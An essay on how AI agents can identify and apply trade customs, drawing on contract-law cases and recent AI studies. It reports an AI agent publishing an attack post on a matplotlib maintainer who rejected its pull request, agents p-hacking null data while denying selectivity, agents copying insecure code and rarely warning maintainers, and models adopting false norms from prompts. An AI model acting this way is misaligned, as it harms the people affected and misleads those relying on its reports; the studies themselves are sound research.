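Both sides of this debate assume that a custom exists before anyone looks for it. Craswell (2009) questions this assumption in *Do Trade Customs Exist?*, comparing customs to the patterns lawyers find in past court decisions. Few legal philosophers would accept without argument that such a pattern exists independently of the goals and beliefs of the person who identifies it. He argues that customs raise the same controversy, and that the premises of the person describing a custom inevitably affect the description.

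The hay figures illustrate his point because they fit a rule that any delivery may vary by 20 bales, a rule that deliveries must average 100, and a habit of forgiving trusted sellers. These lead to different results when a seller delivers 85 bales after a price rise, and the figures can't determine which one to apply. Someone has to decide which differences between past deliveries and this one matter, such as whether the price had moved or whether the parties would meet again.

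McGowan (2002), in *Recognizing Usages of Trade*, looked for the same effect in decisions about shrink-wrap licences, the terms that a software buyer sees only after ordering. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat such terms as part of a deal, despite substantial evidence that the parties had dealt that way before. In 2000 Washington's highest court enforced similar terms on weaker evidence of an established practice. McGowan suggests, without claiming to have proved it, that judges had grown used to the method or accepted the economic arguments for it. In the 1991 case, the software company had tried and failed to get the buyer's express agreement, which probably affected the result.

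In the Washington case, the software company supported its claim with licences from 15 other developers, all written by sellers. McGowan imagines a market in which every seller includes such terms and every buyer ignores them as unenforceable, so the two sides would describe the custom differently. He argues that wide adoption by one side should not be enough to establish a custom. The same caution applies to a language model trained on thousands of suppliers' terms of sale and very little of what restaurant buyers think of them.

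Kraus and Walt concede that few trade practices are clear rules that an outsider could look up. But they reply that ordinary words also have a clear core and disputed edges, and courts interpret words every day. This is a good answer to anyone who concludes that courts should abandon custom for plain meaning, because both require judgement. Postema (2012), discussing an ancient oration on custom by Dio Chrysostom, says that judgement belongs to the people who take part in the shared practice. On that view, the person to ask about the hay is a hay merchant, who would know whether a price rise changes what a seller may do.

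### Surveys

In *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments*, Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017) propose a "survey interpretation method", in which a court presents the disputed language to a large representative sample and adopts the meaning that a majority supports. A survey can also test whether a small change in wording would have made the intended meaning clear. The paper cites trademark and unfair competition law as fields where a similar method already works. According to Analysis Group's *How To Interpret A Contract?*, surveys save courts from guessing how consumers understand the words in consumer contracts.

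A survey corrects the main weakness in Bernstein's cases, since the respondents have no stake in the dispute. It also measures how many people share a meaning. If 900 of 1,000 restaurant owners think "chicken" in a supply order means thighs, a court or a developer has far better evidence than one employee's opinion. If only 520 do, "thighs" is still the correct reading under the majority rule, but the trade has no settled meaning for the word.

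Surveys work less well for practices than for words. People can report what a phrase means to them more easily than how they behave, and a city may have too few poultry wholesalers for a sample. In principle, a survey could measure whether merchants regard a practice as a favour or a duty, which delivery records can't show. Bernstein expects such a survey to fail because it would be prohibitively expensive and merchants would hesitate to take part. An AI agent that needs an answer before Friday couldn't commission one in time, but a developer could survey a trade once and give the results to every agent that works in it.

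### Asking a language model

A model trained on a vast amount of text may seem to contain such a survey already. Arbel and Hoffman's hidden-term experiment gives this idea some support, since the models recovered many missing terms from general expectations about how deals work. But those were written terms in commercial contracts, which are common in training data, whereas a kitchen's habits may never have been written down.

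One way to test whether a model knows something is to reword the question and see whether the answer changes. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) recounts that Arbel and Hoffman tried this on contract interpretation with 20 rewordings of each of five scenarios, and Jonathan Choi expanded the test to 2,000. In Choi's results, some verdicts hardly changed with the wording, while others split almost evenly.

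This unevenness is useful to a developer. If an agent calls a practice customary in 1,950 of 2,000 wordings, the wording is probably not producing the answer, but if it does so in only 1,050, the answer depends largely on how the question was phrased. An agent could run a small version of this check itself by asking both whether restaurants usually accept turkey when chicken runs out and whether they usually refuse it. If the model answers yes to both, its answers are not evidence of what restaurants usually do.

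A model can give stable answers that are wrong, however. A group including Min, Waldon and Schneider (2025) therefore compared models' readings of legal language with those of native English speakers. The models' judgements shifted with subtle changes to the prompt, and even the best-calibrated models predicted the human answers only weakly. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, helped slightly. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) concluded in a follow-up, *Prompting from the bench*, that training on huge amounts of text does not by itself prepare a model to judge ordinary meaning. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) likewise argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

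These experiments concern what words mean to ordinary speakers, so they bear only indirectly on trade practice. Trade practice is probably harder for models to judge, because fewer people know it and they write about it less. The newest models may do better than those in the 2025 study, but a model's bare statement that something is customary has the same defect as the testimony in *Spurgeon*, because it gives a conclusion without the transactions behind it. An agent should look for evidence of the practice, such as a supplier's order records or a trade association's rules, and treat its own impression as a reason to look.

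### Conventions in software projects

Software projects are a promising place to look for a practice because much of the work is recorded. A project's repository holds its code and usually the history of every change. Many projects now also have their own version of a written trade code, a file of instructions for AI coding agents called AGENTS.md or something similar. It might name the tools to use, the tests to run and the preferred style. More than 60,000 open-source repositories have such a file.

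In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They built 138 tasks from real changes to 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such a file. Each agent attempted each task with no file, with the developers' file, and with an AI-generated file. They also used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, an established benchmark drawn from popular projects, on which they tested only generated files. Each of the four agents paired Claude Code, Codex or Qwen Code with a model from 2025.

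The files made little difference to how many tasks the agents solved. Generated files lowered the success rate by 2% on the new tasks and 0.5% on SWE-bench, and the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. All three changes could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.37, 0.87 and 0.21). The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (*p* = 0.038). Generated files increased costs by 20% to 23% because the agents ran more tests, read more files and reasoned for longer. Many of the files included overviews of the project's structure, but these did not help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

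But the agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, the agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. They used tools specific to one project 2.5 times per task when a file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 times otherwise. Part of the difference may arise because a project that doesn't use a tool has no reason to mention it.

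The success rate is a poor measure of whether an agent respects a project's conventions. A task counted as solved if the new code passed the tests, which Gloaguen and colleagues intended any correct solution to pass. Code that broke the project's naming rules or ignored its preferred design could score as well as code that a maintainer would accept. They also removed each project's history, presumably to stop agents from looking up the real fix, but that history was the best evidence of what contributors normally do. So the experiment shows that agents follow written conventions, but not how well they infer unwritten ones. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements that the project's other documents don't contain, such as unusual conventions.

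Other results are mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared ways of supplying the information, such as giving two agents the whole file at the start or only a hint about where to look. Khatri also cites another 2026 study that found savings in time and computation with OpenAI's Codex agents, but objects that it did not control for how the agents received the file. A practitioner's guide, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), lists Khatri's study and that of Gloaguen and colleagues as null or conflicting results, and advises developers to measure such files and maintain them like any other configuration.

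An agent may also never see the file. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found that they look for instructions in different ways. Hermes uses the first file it finds in a fixed order, with AGENTS.md ahead of CLAUDE.md, so it may miss a rule that appears only in CLAUDE.md. It also scans each file for signs of malicious instructions and blocks the whole file if it finds any. Gemini CLI merges instructions from three levels, but only for folders the user trusts. Mistral Vibe reads the top-level file at the start and loads other files only when it opens something in the same part of the project. Two agents working on the same code may therefore have had notice of different rules.

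Written rules also don't always match what people do. Bernstein found that the merchants who drafted trade codes had to choose among competing customs and often tried to improve on them. Files for coding agents can drift from practice too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* mentions a review tool whose header gave the wrong number of rules.

Suppose a project's AGENTS.md requires a test with every change, but only 80 of the last 200 accepted changes included one. The agent should still write a test, even though the count suggests that tests are optional, because the maintainers' instruction outranks the contributors' habit. The count is more useful where the file gives no instruction. If 190 of the 200 changes updated the project's list of new features, the agent has better evidence of regular practice than anybody presented in Bernstein's cases. But it should check who made the updates,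 because the maintainers may add them after accepting a change.

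## Deciding whose practice counts

Proving that a practice exists does not settle whom it binds. Suppose the city's poultry wholesalers can all show that "chicken" means whole birds. Someone who opened her first restaurant last month, or a family ordering food for a wedding, may never have heard of this. A court or an AI agent has to decide whether these buyers belong to the trade and, if they don't, whether they should have known its practices anyway.

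### Members of the trade and outsiders

Under the UCC, a usage counts if the parties work in the trade or if they know, or should know, about it. A new restaurant owner therefore can't escape a trade usage just by pleading ignorance. The usual defence of this rule, which Saidov (2022) describes in *Trade Usages in International Sales Law*, is that it gives newcomers a strong reason to learn the trade's habits quickly. He also records an objection from developing and socialist countries, which feared during negotiations over the UN sales convention (CISG) that their traders would have to follow standards they had no part in making.

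The negotiators responded by making Article 9 of the CISG more demanding. Its first paragraph binds the parties to usages they have agreed on and practices they have established between themselves. Under the second paragraph, a usage also applies without agreement, unless the parties exclude it, but only if it meets two conditions. The parties must have known or ought to have known about it, and it must be widely known and regularly observed in international trade among people who make that type of contract in that particular trade. A custom that everybody follows in one port can satisfy the UCC, which accepts regular observance in a single place, but it fails the second condition in Article 9.

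Like the UCC, Article 9 doesn't specify how many people must follow the practice. In 2000, Austria's Supreme Court required a majority of those doing business in the field, and Saidov prefers this to the vaguer English test of general acceptance. But a minority of firms may do most of the business. In a 2011 American case, the court admitted evidence that eleven of a hundred oil trading companies, which together handled 80% of all crude oil trading, followed an alleged pricing practice. For the restaurant, the habits of a few large chains that buy most of the city's chicken could be a poor guide to what a small kitchen wants.

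Courts also tend to check whether people know a usage but not whether they follow it. One American appeals court applied Incoterms, a published set of definitions for shipping terms, because they were well known in international trade. Saidov objects that the court never asked whether traders regularly observed them. A language model trained mostly on written terms could easily make the same mistake.

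### What is chicken?

The best-known case on a newcomer to a trade is *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp* (Friendly, 1960), which opens with the question "what is chicken?" In May 1957 B.N.S., a New York company, agreed to sell frozen chicken to Frigaliment, a Swiss one. The first of two contracts covered 75,000 pounds of birds weighing 2½ to 3 pounds each, at $33 per hundred pounds, and 25,000 pounds of smaller birds at $36.50. When the shipment reached Switzerland, Frigaliment found that the larger birds were stewing chickens. It had expected young birds for broiling and frying, and it protested at once. B.N.S. shipped more stewing chickens under the second contract, and Frigaliment sued.

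Dictionaries supported both meanings, and the contract didn't settle the matter. Frigaliment pointed out that the smaller birds had to be young, because old ones don't come in that size, and argued that the larger birds must be young too. Friendly answered that a seller could fill an order for apples of two sizes with two different kinds of apple.

Frigaliment then argued that "chicken" meant young chicken in the poultry trade. But B.N.S. had entered that trade only in 1957, so under the older New York law that Friendly applied, Frigaliment had to prove either that B.N.S. actually knew of the usage or that the usage was so widely known that a court could infer B.N.S. knew of it. Frigaliment had no proof of actual knowledge. To infer knowledge, an 1872 precedent required a usage so long established, well known and universal that the parties must have had it in mind.

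The evidence fell well short of that. A buyer for Swiss cooperatives testified that he would take "chicken" to mean a broiler, yet in his own contracts he wrote "broiler" or "fowl" to be safe. An officer of a company that had supplied B.N.S. testified that the word excluded stewing chickens. But when B.N.S. had asked him for chickens, he asked which kind it wanted and then supplied stewing birds. Several published price lists did distinguish "chicken" from "fowl". On the other side, the operator of a processing plant testified that "Chicken is everything except a goose, a duck, and a turkey." The Department of Agriculture's regulations listed stewing chickens as a class of chicken, and the contract referred to government grading.

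The price also favoured B.N.S. The contract price was 33 cents a pound, when young birds of the larger size cost 35 to 37 cents and B.N.S. could buy stewing chickens for 30. Supplying young birds would have lost B.N.S. between $1,500 and $3,000 on the larger birds in the first contract, and Frigaliment could hardly have expected it to take a deliberate loss.

Friendly found that B.N.S. had sincerely believed stewing chickens would satisfy the contract, and that its belief matched one accepted meaning of the word. He dismissed Frigaliment's claim because it had not met its burden of proving the narrower meaning, and he didn't decide what Frigaliment had believed. His decision is therefore weak authority for the view that poultry traders use "chicken" to mean any chicken. B.N.S.'s inexperience raised the standard of proof, but because the trade's witnesses disagreed, Frigaliment might well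 have lost to an experienced seller too.

Today the CISG would normally govern the same sale, because both Switzerland and the United States have joined it. Frigaliment would then have to show a usage in the international poultry trade, and testimony about what New York dealers mean would not be enough.

### Consumers, neighbouring trades and local customs

A consumer is further outside the trade than B.N.S. was. The CISG mostly avoids the problem by excluding goods bought for personal or household use. The family ordering for a wedding doesn't work in the poultry trade, so under the UCC the wholesalers' usage matters only if the family knew or should have known about it. They can be expected to know that a butcher weighs chicken raw, but they have no reason to know that wholesalers use "chicken" to mean whole birds.

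Two businesses can also deal in the same product but belong to different trades. In a 1984 North Dakota case about durum wheat, which Saidov discusses, buyers in the general grain and feed market customarily accepted defective wheat at a reduced price. Buyers of wheat for human consumption had no such custom, so the court had to decide which market the sale belonged to. By the same reasoning, if pet food makers routinely accept bruised chickens at a discount, a wholesaler can't hold a restaurant to that practice merely because it sells to both.

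A party may have to learn the customs of the people it chooses to serve. On Saidov's reading of *Nanakuli*, the court treated price protection as a practice of businesses in Hawaii generally and held Shell to it. If neither side had reason to know the other's custom, they share no usage, and a court has to fill the gap some other way.

National and international customs can conflict too. In its 2000 decision on the Austrian timber trade, the Austrian Supreme Court was willing to apply local usages under Article 9's second paragraph to parties who were based in the area or had continuously done business there for a considerable time. Saidov thinks this misreads the paragraph, since a local custom doesn't become international just because both parties know it. He would apply such a custom only if the parties' own dealings showed that they had accepted it, which brings it under the first paragraph.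 Both approaches may lead to the same result for an established buyer of Austrian timber, and neither binds a foreign buyer making a first purchase to the local custom.

A single firm's habits are not a usage of its trade. In a 1995 Chinese arbitration, a party relied on one company's practice of opening letters of credit (banks' promises to pay) 15 days before shipment, but the tribunal refused to treat this as a practice of the international wool industry. A workplace's habits are still good evidence of what people there want from each other. If an accounting office rounds figures to the nearest hundred dollars in its internal summaries, while accountants elsewhere give exact amounts, an AI agent preparing a summary for a colleague in that office should round. If the summary is going to another firm, the agent should give exact figures or state that it has rounded them, because readers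 there would otherwise assume they are exact.

### An AI agent that serves a layperson

An AI agent may know far more about a trade than the person it works for. It should use that knowledge when it writes to people in the trade, but not to reinterpret what that person said. Suppose poultry wholesalers count both halves of a bird's breast as one "breast". A man planning a wedding tells his agent to order "80 chicken breasts", one for each guest. He means 80 halves, so the agent should order 40 of what the wholesaler calls breasts.

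If the agent gets this wrong, the man's own ignorance may not protect him. The law often treats a human agent's knowledge about a deal as the principal's knowledge. If courts extended that rule to AI agents, a wholesaler could argue that the man "should have known" the usage because his agent's model had learned it in training. Since a model's training covers almost every trade, laypeople who used AI agents would lose most of the protection the law gives outsiders. It would be fairer to ask what the man himself had reason to know. But the wholesaler can't tell whom an order is for, so the agent should say it is buying for a private customer and state the quantity in plain words.

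What an agent says about its principal's words can also matter. In *Frigaliment*, B.N.S. testified that it had asked the Swiss company's go-between in New York what kind of chickens the company wanted, and that he had answered "any kind of chickens." The company objected that he had no authority to interpret its cable. Friendly replied that the company could not rely on the cable to define "chicken" and also reject the explanation given by the man it had entrusted with the cable. An AI purchasing agent that casually tells a supplier "any chicken is fine" could create the same problem for its owner.

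### The matplotlib episode

An agent's work can also reach a community that its principal doesn't belong to. This happened in February 2026 with matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He says an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's code. He closed it because the project required the involvement of a human who understood each change. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, and later apologised.

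Other sources support the main facts. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) reports that Shambaugh rejected the code because contributions had to come from people. Willison (2026) identifies the request as number 31132, a response to an issue labelled "Good first issue". It is less certain who was behind the blog post. The agent's operator came forward anonymously and denied directing the attack. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the post, and 5% that there was no agent at all.

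The operator reports telling the agent to find bugs in science-related open-source projects, fix them and open pull requests. The instruction didn't specify which projects accept work from AI agents or which tasks an agent may take. In its blog post, the agent appealed to the broad principle that projects should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. Many programmers would agree with that in general, and the label "Good first issue" seems to invite anyone to contribute.

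The label had a narrower purpose at matplotlib. Shambaugh had found the possible speed improvement himself, and he spent longer describing and measuring it than he would have needed to make the change. He left it for a beginner because maintainers use such tasks to teach people who may stay with the project. An agent that completes one takes away the lesson, even if its code is perfect. (In this case the maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth adding anyway.)

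Matplotlib's practice should have governed here, because its volunteers had to review the code and maintain it afterwards. The agent could also have found out about it. Larson (2026), in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, points out that the project already published a clear policy on generative AI. In the restrictions section of one copy of its *Contributing guide*, Matplotlib tells people not to post language model output as comments. In the more explicit version now on its website, Matplotlib lists agents that open issues or pull requests among the unacceptable uses of AI, and warns that it will close AI-generated requests on good first issues.

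The agent couldn't have learned this from open-source practice in general, because projects differ. The *AI Policy* of NumPy, a neighbouring Python project, also forbids agents to submit pull requests autonomously. Meltano's *agentic coding* guide is more permissive. It gives tips for using agents effectively, but it requires a person to review the final changes and asks contributors to disclose the tool they used. An operator who mostly sent the agent replies of five to ten words may not have met even that standard.

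### Which culture a model assumes

The matplotlib agent could have read the project's guide. But often an agent has no such document and no indication of which community it is dealing with, so it relies on what its model learned in training. Researchers have measured these defaults for everyday manners in different countries, but not for trade practices.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours were in each of ten situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict each society's average ratings, and then to rate the same 150 scenarios with no society named. When no society was named, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own predictions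 for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest.

But the default did not match Americans' survey answers especially closely. When Eriksson and colleagues ranked the 90 societies by how closely their ratings matched each model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. The models had apparently defaulted to a picture of America that was not quite accurate.

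Other studies find a similar tendency, with exceptions. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested eight models and found that most leaned towards American culture when none was specified. Seven moved closer to a culture when told to adopt it. However, the models had trouble with Japan and China, even though two came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) reports a more mixed pattern for abstract concepts. The default treatment of time was closer to the American version than to the Indian or Brazilian one, but the default treatment of success was closer to the Japanese version than to the American one.

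Naming the country helps, but not enough. Eriksson and colleagues found that the models estimated differences between societies at less than half their real size. Their predictions of which societies were stricter or more relaxed about a given behaviour correlated only weakly with the survey, at 0.23 to 0.33 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Asking in the local language improved the results modestly.

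In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a prompt also describes the local norm. They wrote 9,261 scenarios based on published profiles of 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, which the host should put aside to open later. Three fairly small models gave advice in their own words, and two other models judged whether it fitted the norm in the country's profile. The table shows the share of answers that fitted the norm.

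| What the prompt contained | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation only | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| The situation and the country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| The same, with the country's norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| The same, with a false norm instead | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

When the prompt contained only the situation, the models' advice fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points better than those of the other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. So a restaurant owner in Jakarta should at least include the location in the agent's standing instructions. Describing the local practice helps much more, if the description is accurate.

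The results with false norms are more worrying for an agent that negotiates with outsiders. The models had often learned the right norm but did not use it when the prompt contradicted it. When Arif and colleagues stopped Llama and Gemma from using the false statement while answering, the share of suitable answers rose to 58.0% and 66.5%, almost the same as when the prompt named only the country. Training on examples of false norms raised the share to between 85% and 93%, even for countries not in the training examples. A supplier who writes "restaurants here always accept frozen birds" may be describing a real custom or trying to sell off frozen stock, and a model of this kind without that training would probably treat the claim as true in either case.

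## Rejecting practices that are unlawful or unreasonable

Even if the supplier is telling the truth and restaurants in the city accept frozen birds, the agent still has to decide whether its owner should. A practice can be regular, well known and easy to prove, and still break the law or hurt people who had no part in it. If cooks in every kitchen on the street chop salad on boards they have just used for raw chicken, an agent writing instructions for a new cook should leave that habit out, even if the owner asked for "the usual routine".

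### Limits on custom in contract law

Under older law, a party relying on a trade custom had to show that it was reasonable. The UCC's official comments, as published by the Hawaii State Legislature, reverse this burden, so a practice that a trade has accepted counts as reasonable until somebody shows otherwise. Courts can still reject a usage if "an unconscionable or dishonest practice should become standard."

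A term is unconscionable if it is so unfair to one side that a court will not enforce it. The comments apply the same policy to terms that enter a contract through usage. Even if every poultry wholesaler in the city charged restaurants for missing birds unless the restaurant complained within five minutes of delivery, a court could refuse to enforce the practice.

The UCC also requires both sides to perform and enforce a contract in good faith, which for merchants means being honest and following reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. This duty limits how a party may use even an acceptable custom. If the trade accepts slightly light deliveries because nobody can pack birds to the exact gram, a supplier that deliberately packs 49 kg for every order of 50 kg is abusing an allowance meant for accidental shortfalls.

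If a practice breaks mandatory law, a court can reject it without asking whether it is fair. For example, wholesalers who agree on prices among themselves can't defend the agreement by proving that they have always done so.

Unconscionability and good faith mainly protect the people who made the contract. A court doesn't strike out a term just because it is hard on a neighbour, so outsiders have to rely on other law, such as negligence. The merchants' standard of fair dealing is also partly circular, since a court looks to the trade to learn what counts as fair.

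### The tugs without working radios

The best-known American decision on custom and negligence is *The T.J. Hooper* (Learned Hand, 1932). Two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. A government weather station broadcast forecasts every morning and evening. The masters of four other tows took shelter at the Delaware Breakwater, largely because of the morning forecast or a similar report. The evening forecast was worse, but the masters of the two tugs did not hear it because their personal radios were broken. The tugs' owner had not supplied radios, and only one company in the business did.

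Hand held that the tugs were unseaworthy without working radios. He accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common care, but he denied that a trade may set its own standard, since the whole trade may have been too slow to adopt useful new equipment. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges had no other way to learn of some dangers. The barges' owner shared the loss because the barges leaked and their pumps failed. Each tug owed half the damages for its barge, and tug and barge were jointly liable to the owners of the coal.

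This famous remark about slow trades goes further than the case required. Hand also wrote that there was "no custom at all" about receivers, because some tugs had them and some did not, so he had no settled practice to override. He thought that when part of a trade has already adopted a precaution, a court can at least conclude that those people were right and the others too slack.

The federal radio statute did not protect the tugs' owner either. It concerned transmitters, which are used to call for help, and the tugs had needed receivers. So a company could comply with the statute, do what most of its competitors did, and still be negligent.

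Courts can give weight to custom without always following it. In a law review article on negligence, Solomon doubts that jurors are well suited to identifying social norms and suggests presumptive rules that defer to custom, statutes and the market. Such a presumption would still let a judge reject custom in a case like Hand's, where there is good reason to think the trade has fallen behind.

### Parties who can bargain and outsiders who can't

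The legal scholar Richard Epstein defended custom against the broad reading of Hand's opinion. In *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992), he argues that custom deserves deference where the people at risk already deal with the people who take the precautions. A barge owner, for example, chooses a tug company and pays it. Suppose a radio costs $100 a year and prevents $500 of expected damage to barges. Both sides gain if the company fits one and charges $300 more a year for towing. Tug companies and barge owners know more than a judge looking at a single wreck about whether radios are worth the money. If they have long dealt with each other and still don't use radios, perhaps the radios aren't worth it.

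This reasoning applies only once a trade has had time to bargain over a device, so it doesn't cover one that has only just become affordable. It also doesn't extend to strangers, where Epstein's defence is weakest. Suppose the radio prevents only $60 of damage to barges but $500 of damage to fishing boats that drifting barges would hit. The tug company and the barge owner save money by leaving it out, and the fishermen, who bear most of the damage, have no say in the custom. The coal's owners were somewhere in between, because they had contracts with the barge company but none with the tugs, and could influence the choice of tug only indirectly.

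Even customers may have little say in a practice. For decades, Americans who sold a house commonly paid a commission of 5% or 6%, which their agent often split evenly with the buyer's agent. The National Association of Realtors, the main trade association, required the seller's agent to offer the buyer's agent some payment before listing a house in the shared databases that most agents used. In October 2023, in *Burnett v. National Association of Realtors*, a federal jury in Missouri found that the association and several large brokerages had conspired to keep commissions high, and it set damages at about $1.8 billion. The association denied wrongdoing but agreed in March 2024 to pay $418 million, ban such offers from the databases, and require a written agreement between buyers and their agents before a house tour.

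The practice would have passed nearly every test for a custom. It was old, open, regular and written down, and every seller had signed a contract that included it. But agents had made the rule through their own association, and a seller who wanted to reach most buyers could not easily avoid it. Epstein's defence assumes that customers can turn to a competitor with better terms. If the competitors have agreed on the terms, a signed contract is poor evidence that the custom suits both sides.

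An AI agent can use the same distinction. It can normally trust custom about delivery times or the size of a chicken portion, because the restaurant and its suppliers are both affected and can object. It should be more careful with a custom that disadvantages diners, neighbours or job applicants.

### Bad habits learned in training

An AI system can pick up a questionable practice from its training, the material it works with, or the person who instructs it. Practices from training are the hardest for a principal to see because they don't appear anywhere in the task.

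Hiring is a clear example because racial discrimination is illegal in the United States but still common enough to measure. In a large field experiment, American employers called back applicants with distinctively white names 1.6 percentage points more often than otherwise equivalent applicants with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) repeated the experiment with 14 language models as the screeners, using about 6,000 real job postings. Each model saw 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. The prompt did not mention race or any employer's habits.

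GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points, slightly more than the human employers did. Of the 13 models released since 2024, some showed no clear gap and the others favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues think that later training to improve the models' behaviour explains the change, but they did not test this, and the panel contains only one model from before 2024. If they are right, developers can remove a habit that a model has copied from people, but they can also overcorrect, and the law forbids employers to favour either group.

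Models have also copied a habit from researchers. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and many researchers treat a result as a discovery only if its p-value is below 0.05, and otherwise as showing no effect. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with questions that researchers had earlier gotten wrong. In one, patients lived an average of 8.2 months in group A and 7.5 in group B. The models had to choose the most accurate summary of these averages, so the p-value was irrelevant, but their answers depended on whether it was just below or just above 0.05 or 0.10. Giving the models the American Statistical Association's advice against such thresholds did not help and arguably made the answers worse.

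Newer models may well pass this test, but the result suggests that a sentence in the prompt may not be enough to correct a learned habit.

### Insecure code copied from the project

Programmers usually want new code to match the code around it, which is sensible unless the existing code is unsafe. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, measured what happens when agents work in projects with unsafe code. They took 20 places in five real C and C++ projects where a programmer had once made a dangerous memory error, removed the code there and asked agents to write it again. Each task came in two versions, which differed only in how similar code elsewhere in the project was written. Most of that code was secure in one version (for example, it checked that data would fit into the space reserved for it) and insecure in the other.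 They then built the program and fed it an input known to trigger the original error.

All five agents produced a smaller share of secure solutions in the insecure projects, by 35.4 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol fell the furthest, from 91% to 42%. The effect was much smaller in a second experiment, in which agents wrote a new web application next to finished ones that they had no need to read. Compared with having no neighbours, insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure applications by 3.4 points, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. Types of flaw that couldn't occur in the new application made little difference. So the agents mainly copied patterns that fitted the task.

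Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. In the C and C++ projects, the gap between secure and insecure surrounding code was 25 to 49 points with no extra instruction. It grew to 39 to 55 points when the prompt told agents to follow the project's structure and style. A warning not to copy bugs, or a general reminder about security, reduced the gap to 11 to 32 points. In the web applications, the warning also made agents learn less from secure surrounding code, which suggests it made them rely less on existing code of any kind.

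When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the error 69.9% of the time, so they often had the knowledge they needed to avoid it. When asked in a separate conversation why they had written the code that way, they cited similarly flawed code elsewhere in the project 76.5% of the time. Such explanations may not reflect the real cause, but the experiment itself shows that the surrounding code mattered. The agents rarely warned anyone about the flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the problem in its final message in 11.8% of the flawed solutions, Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%, and the other three agents never did.

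An earlier experiment, *SoK (2025)*, found no such benefit from good examples. It used 200 flawed functions and their repaired versions, and models that saw the repaired code reproduced vulnerabilities no less often than models that saw the flawed code. Those models received functions on their own, whereas the agents in the newer study had to explore a project and fit their code into it. The newer design is closer to how programmers use agents now, and its paired tasks better isolate the effect of the surrounding code.

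An agent can avoid much of this by asking what a convention is for. Some conventions, such as naming rules or the order of files, are useful because everybody follows them. Omitting a safety check has no such benefit, even if the whole project does it. The agent should therefore copy the project's names and layout, add the check, and tell the maintainers that similar code elsewhere lacks it.

### Questionable statistics on request

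Researchers and companies often want a positive result, and an analyst can usually find one by trying enough outcomes, subgroups and methods. If an analyst runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reporting only the results below 0.05 is called p-hacking.

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four AI agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. A single test chosen in advance would be significant about 5% of the time. The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 88%. The prompt did not ask them to cheat. An agent that looks at the data before choosing its analysis can produce this bias without intending to.

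Gunsilius and colleagues also devised a correction, which relies on the fact that an AI agent, unlike a human analyst, can be restarted with no memory of its earlier work. They run the agent again on many smaller samples of the data and compare how often it picks the same analysis overall with how often it does so when the result looks at least as good as the original. If the second rate is twice the first, they double the reported p-value, so 0.03 becomes 0.06. In their simulations, this brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. The method works only if how the agent chooses is reasonably stable, and repeated runs cost money. But it doesn't rely on the agent's own account, which is useful because some agents were highly selective about their results while claiming not to be.

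An explicit request can also change an agent's conclusion with little change in its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on data that 73 human teams had already used to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. With a neutral prompt, 10% of Claude Code's runs concluded that immigration reduces support. When the prompt told the agent to look for findings that supported this conclusion, 90% of runs reached it. The agent's estimates hardly changed, but it had mostly dropped its rule for turning them into a verdict. Giving the agents anti-immigration views, without asking for a particular result, changed their methods but not their verdicts.

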